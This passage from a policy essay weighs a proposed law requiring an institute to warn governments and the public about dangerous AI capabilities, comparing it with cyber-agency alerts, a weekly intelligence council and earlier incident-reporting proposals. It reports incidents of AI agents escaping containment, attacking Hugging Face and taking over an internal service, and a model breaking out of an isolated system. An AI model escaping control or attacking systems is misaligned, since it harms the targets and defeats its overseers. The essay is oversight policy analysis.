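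A similar jump in biological abilities would expose a larger weakness. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that Mythos was fairly easy to deal with because software companies might need only a few weeks to repair their code. Vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take far longer. If the institute waits for a model to pass the figure, even a prompt warning could come years too late. For biology, the law should add a lower figure at which the institute sends health ministries an observation, like the Danish council's, so that they can start preparing early.

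### Helping attackers and hurting companies

A public warning can help attackers even if it contains no instructions. A criminal who learns that AI can find weaknesses in a certain kind of software knows that using it to look for them is worth the money. Kolt and colleagues raised the related problem in 2024 that malicious people could intercept a confidential report, or its intended recipients could misuse it.

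The 30 days of confidentiality give defenders a head start, and the draft keeps the most dangerous details out of the published version. A drafter could adapt the wording of that exclusion from California's law. According to the text on CounselStack, the state's annual report must leave out anything that would compromise developers' trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A warning law should drop trade secrets from that list or define them narrowly, because a developer could claim that almost any test result is a trade secret.

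Official secrecy also achieves less when the developer has already announced the ability, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The objection remains strong for biological weapons, because the public can do very little with a warning about them and a few people might learn something dangerous from it. In those cases the inspector should be more willing to extend the delay.

Another worry is that a warning will move share prices or send customers to a rival whose model is no safer. When OpenAI's agents were found to have attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping containment. KQED noted that the others could have had such incidents without disclosing them, and Meta disclosed one within days. If disclosure is voluntary, the companies that look hardest for faults and admit them can appear the most dangerous.

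Compulsory notification reduces this unfairness because every developer has to report. Before publishing, the institute could also test comparable models and name all those with the same fault. It should not delay the confidential warning while it does so, because the people at risk are already exposed to the first model. For listed companies, it could publish after the stock exchange closes. It should also bar its staff from owning shares in AI developers. The developer would still lose some business if the warning turned out to be wrong, and the draft offers it only a correction.

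A duty to report bad test results may also make developers test less. Kolt and colleagues list this among the obstacles to their own scheme. The institute's right of access partly addresses the problem, because the institute could run a test that the developer had avoided. But no institute could repeat every test at every company, so the law would also need to set a minimum amount of testing.

### An institute that depends on developers

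An institute that needs developers' cooperation may keep quiet to preserve it. A company can also limit an inquiry when investigators need its permission, as OpenAI did after the July attack. It allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what had happened. According to Mission Local, they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident.

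Their report was valuable, and no law required OpenAI to give them access. But the agreed limits excluded the matters a warning agency would most need to understand, such as what the company knew in early July and why it thought the problem was over.

Under the draft, the institute could order OpenAI to hand over the missing weeks of records, and outside reviewers could set their own terms. The institute's staff would still need the company's engineers to explain unfamiliar systems. Leicht and Phillips-Robins favour the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for voluntary testing partly because it offers the best chance of a cooperative relationship with developers. That is a sensible reason to test models there, but it is also a reason to doubt that the Center would embarrass a developer without a legal deadline and an inspector reading its log.

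### Cyber agencies already issue alerts

A new institute could duplicate work that cybersecurity agencies do well. CISA's August listing gave organisations specific flaws to repair. In October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, handling and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). In early December, CISA issued further guidance on containing intrusions by AI agents more quickly (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

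This objection is right about how to deliver warnings. CISA already works with the companies that run power grids and water systems, and an institute would waste years building its own contacts. The institute should send warnings about cyberattacks through CISA, just as it should send biological ones through health agencies.

But the alerts do not replace a duty to warn about models. A hospital can learn from a list of software flaws what to repair, but not that a new kind of attacker can find such flaws by itself. The October practices came three months after the attack, and companies are free to ignore them. CISA also has no reason to examine a model that might help somebody make a biological virus, and it is not at the centre of federal AI policy. Geller (2026) reported in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force did not include CISA, and experts warned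 that the group could stumble without it when working with infrastructure operators.

### Easterly's weekly council

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, argues in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (August 2026) that the government could build an early-warning system without a new agency or statute. Before the attacks of September 2001, different parts of the American government held pieces of evidence, but nobody combined them into a picture alarming enough to act on. Easterly sees the same pattern in the space shuttle Challenger disaster, the financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident, where institutions discounted signs of danger because acting on uncertain evidence seemed costly or alarmist.

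Easterly's remedy is a weekly council of technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of foreign and openly available models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the evidence was, and what the government should do if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, what the members did not know, and practical steps to reduce the risk.

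The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly wants this official because an earlier CISA partnership with technology companies got fierce competitors to share information about threats but had no regular schedule and no power to make anything happen.

The council has two advantages over the draft. A president could set it up in a week, while the bills before Congress may never pass. It would also consider weak signs together, whereas the draft makes each developer judge its own events one at a time. The draft would not have required anyone to report a failed attack on an internal service in May, but the attack might have interested a council that had just heard that an early version of Mythos broke out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to.

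The July attack also shows the proposed council's limits. The council could have met at most once between the outage on 4 July and the start of the attack on 9 July, and OpenAI would have been free not to mention an outage it thought it had dealt with. A statute could require the company to report and penalise it for omissions. It could also require the White House official to respond by a deadline. Under Easterly's plan, that official could read an alarming assessment and do nothing, and the public would not know because the assessment is classified. A later president could also abolish the council as easily as this one could create it.

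A statute also has drawbacks. Company engineers may speak less freely if what they say can lead to an order against their employer. Definitions written in 2026 may not fit the models of 2028, and Congress is slow to amend them. Developers on the council would help assess dangers from their own products and would hear about their rivals' faults.

The two ideas fit together fairly well. The president could start the council now and ask developers to report their near misses to it. Congress could later make those reports compulsory and give the institute the duty to warn, while the council kept combining evidence from companies and intelligence agencies. The institute should decide on warnings without the companies present.

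### What to report and what to have ready

Kolt and colleagues proposed a broader reporting system in 2024. At the time, a US executive order required developers to share some safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the proposal, developers would tell the government about their current and planned training, including the computing power and data involved. They would also share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with other developers and independent experts. The reports would cover near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to find software flaws or copy itself.

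They thought the system could begin voluntarily. Developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they took part in good faith, which would discourage them from dropping out. A law that made reporting compulsory could protect developers from some legal liability for what they disclosed and punish careless or deliberate misreporting. Different agencies could receive different information, so a report of a biological danger might go straight to biosecurity specialists.

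The plan would have handled the July outage more simply than the draft's four questions do, because an agent's takeover of an internal service is plainly at least a near miss. But Kolt and colleagues left open when a developer would have to report, which could be a set number of days before release or whenever a model reached a certain level of ability. A deadline tied to release would have missed the July agents, since OpenAI was still testing an unreleased model. Kolt and colleagues also offered less guidance on what the government should do once it had the information.

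By 2026, after Mythos, people were proposing ways to address that problem. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the government to hire more technical staff and develop standard tests before the next alarming model appears. For models that anyone can download, they want testers to assume that users will remove the safeguards. For biological threats, they suggest screening orders of genetic material, monitoring for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment. They expect executive action before legislation.

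Some of these preparations would be useful even if the warning never came, since monitoring for new pathogens also catches natural outbreaks. They would also let the institute recommend more actions when it issues a warning. A health ministry that has stockpiled protective equipment can distribute it within days, while one that hasn't must first wait to buy it alongside other buyers.
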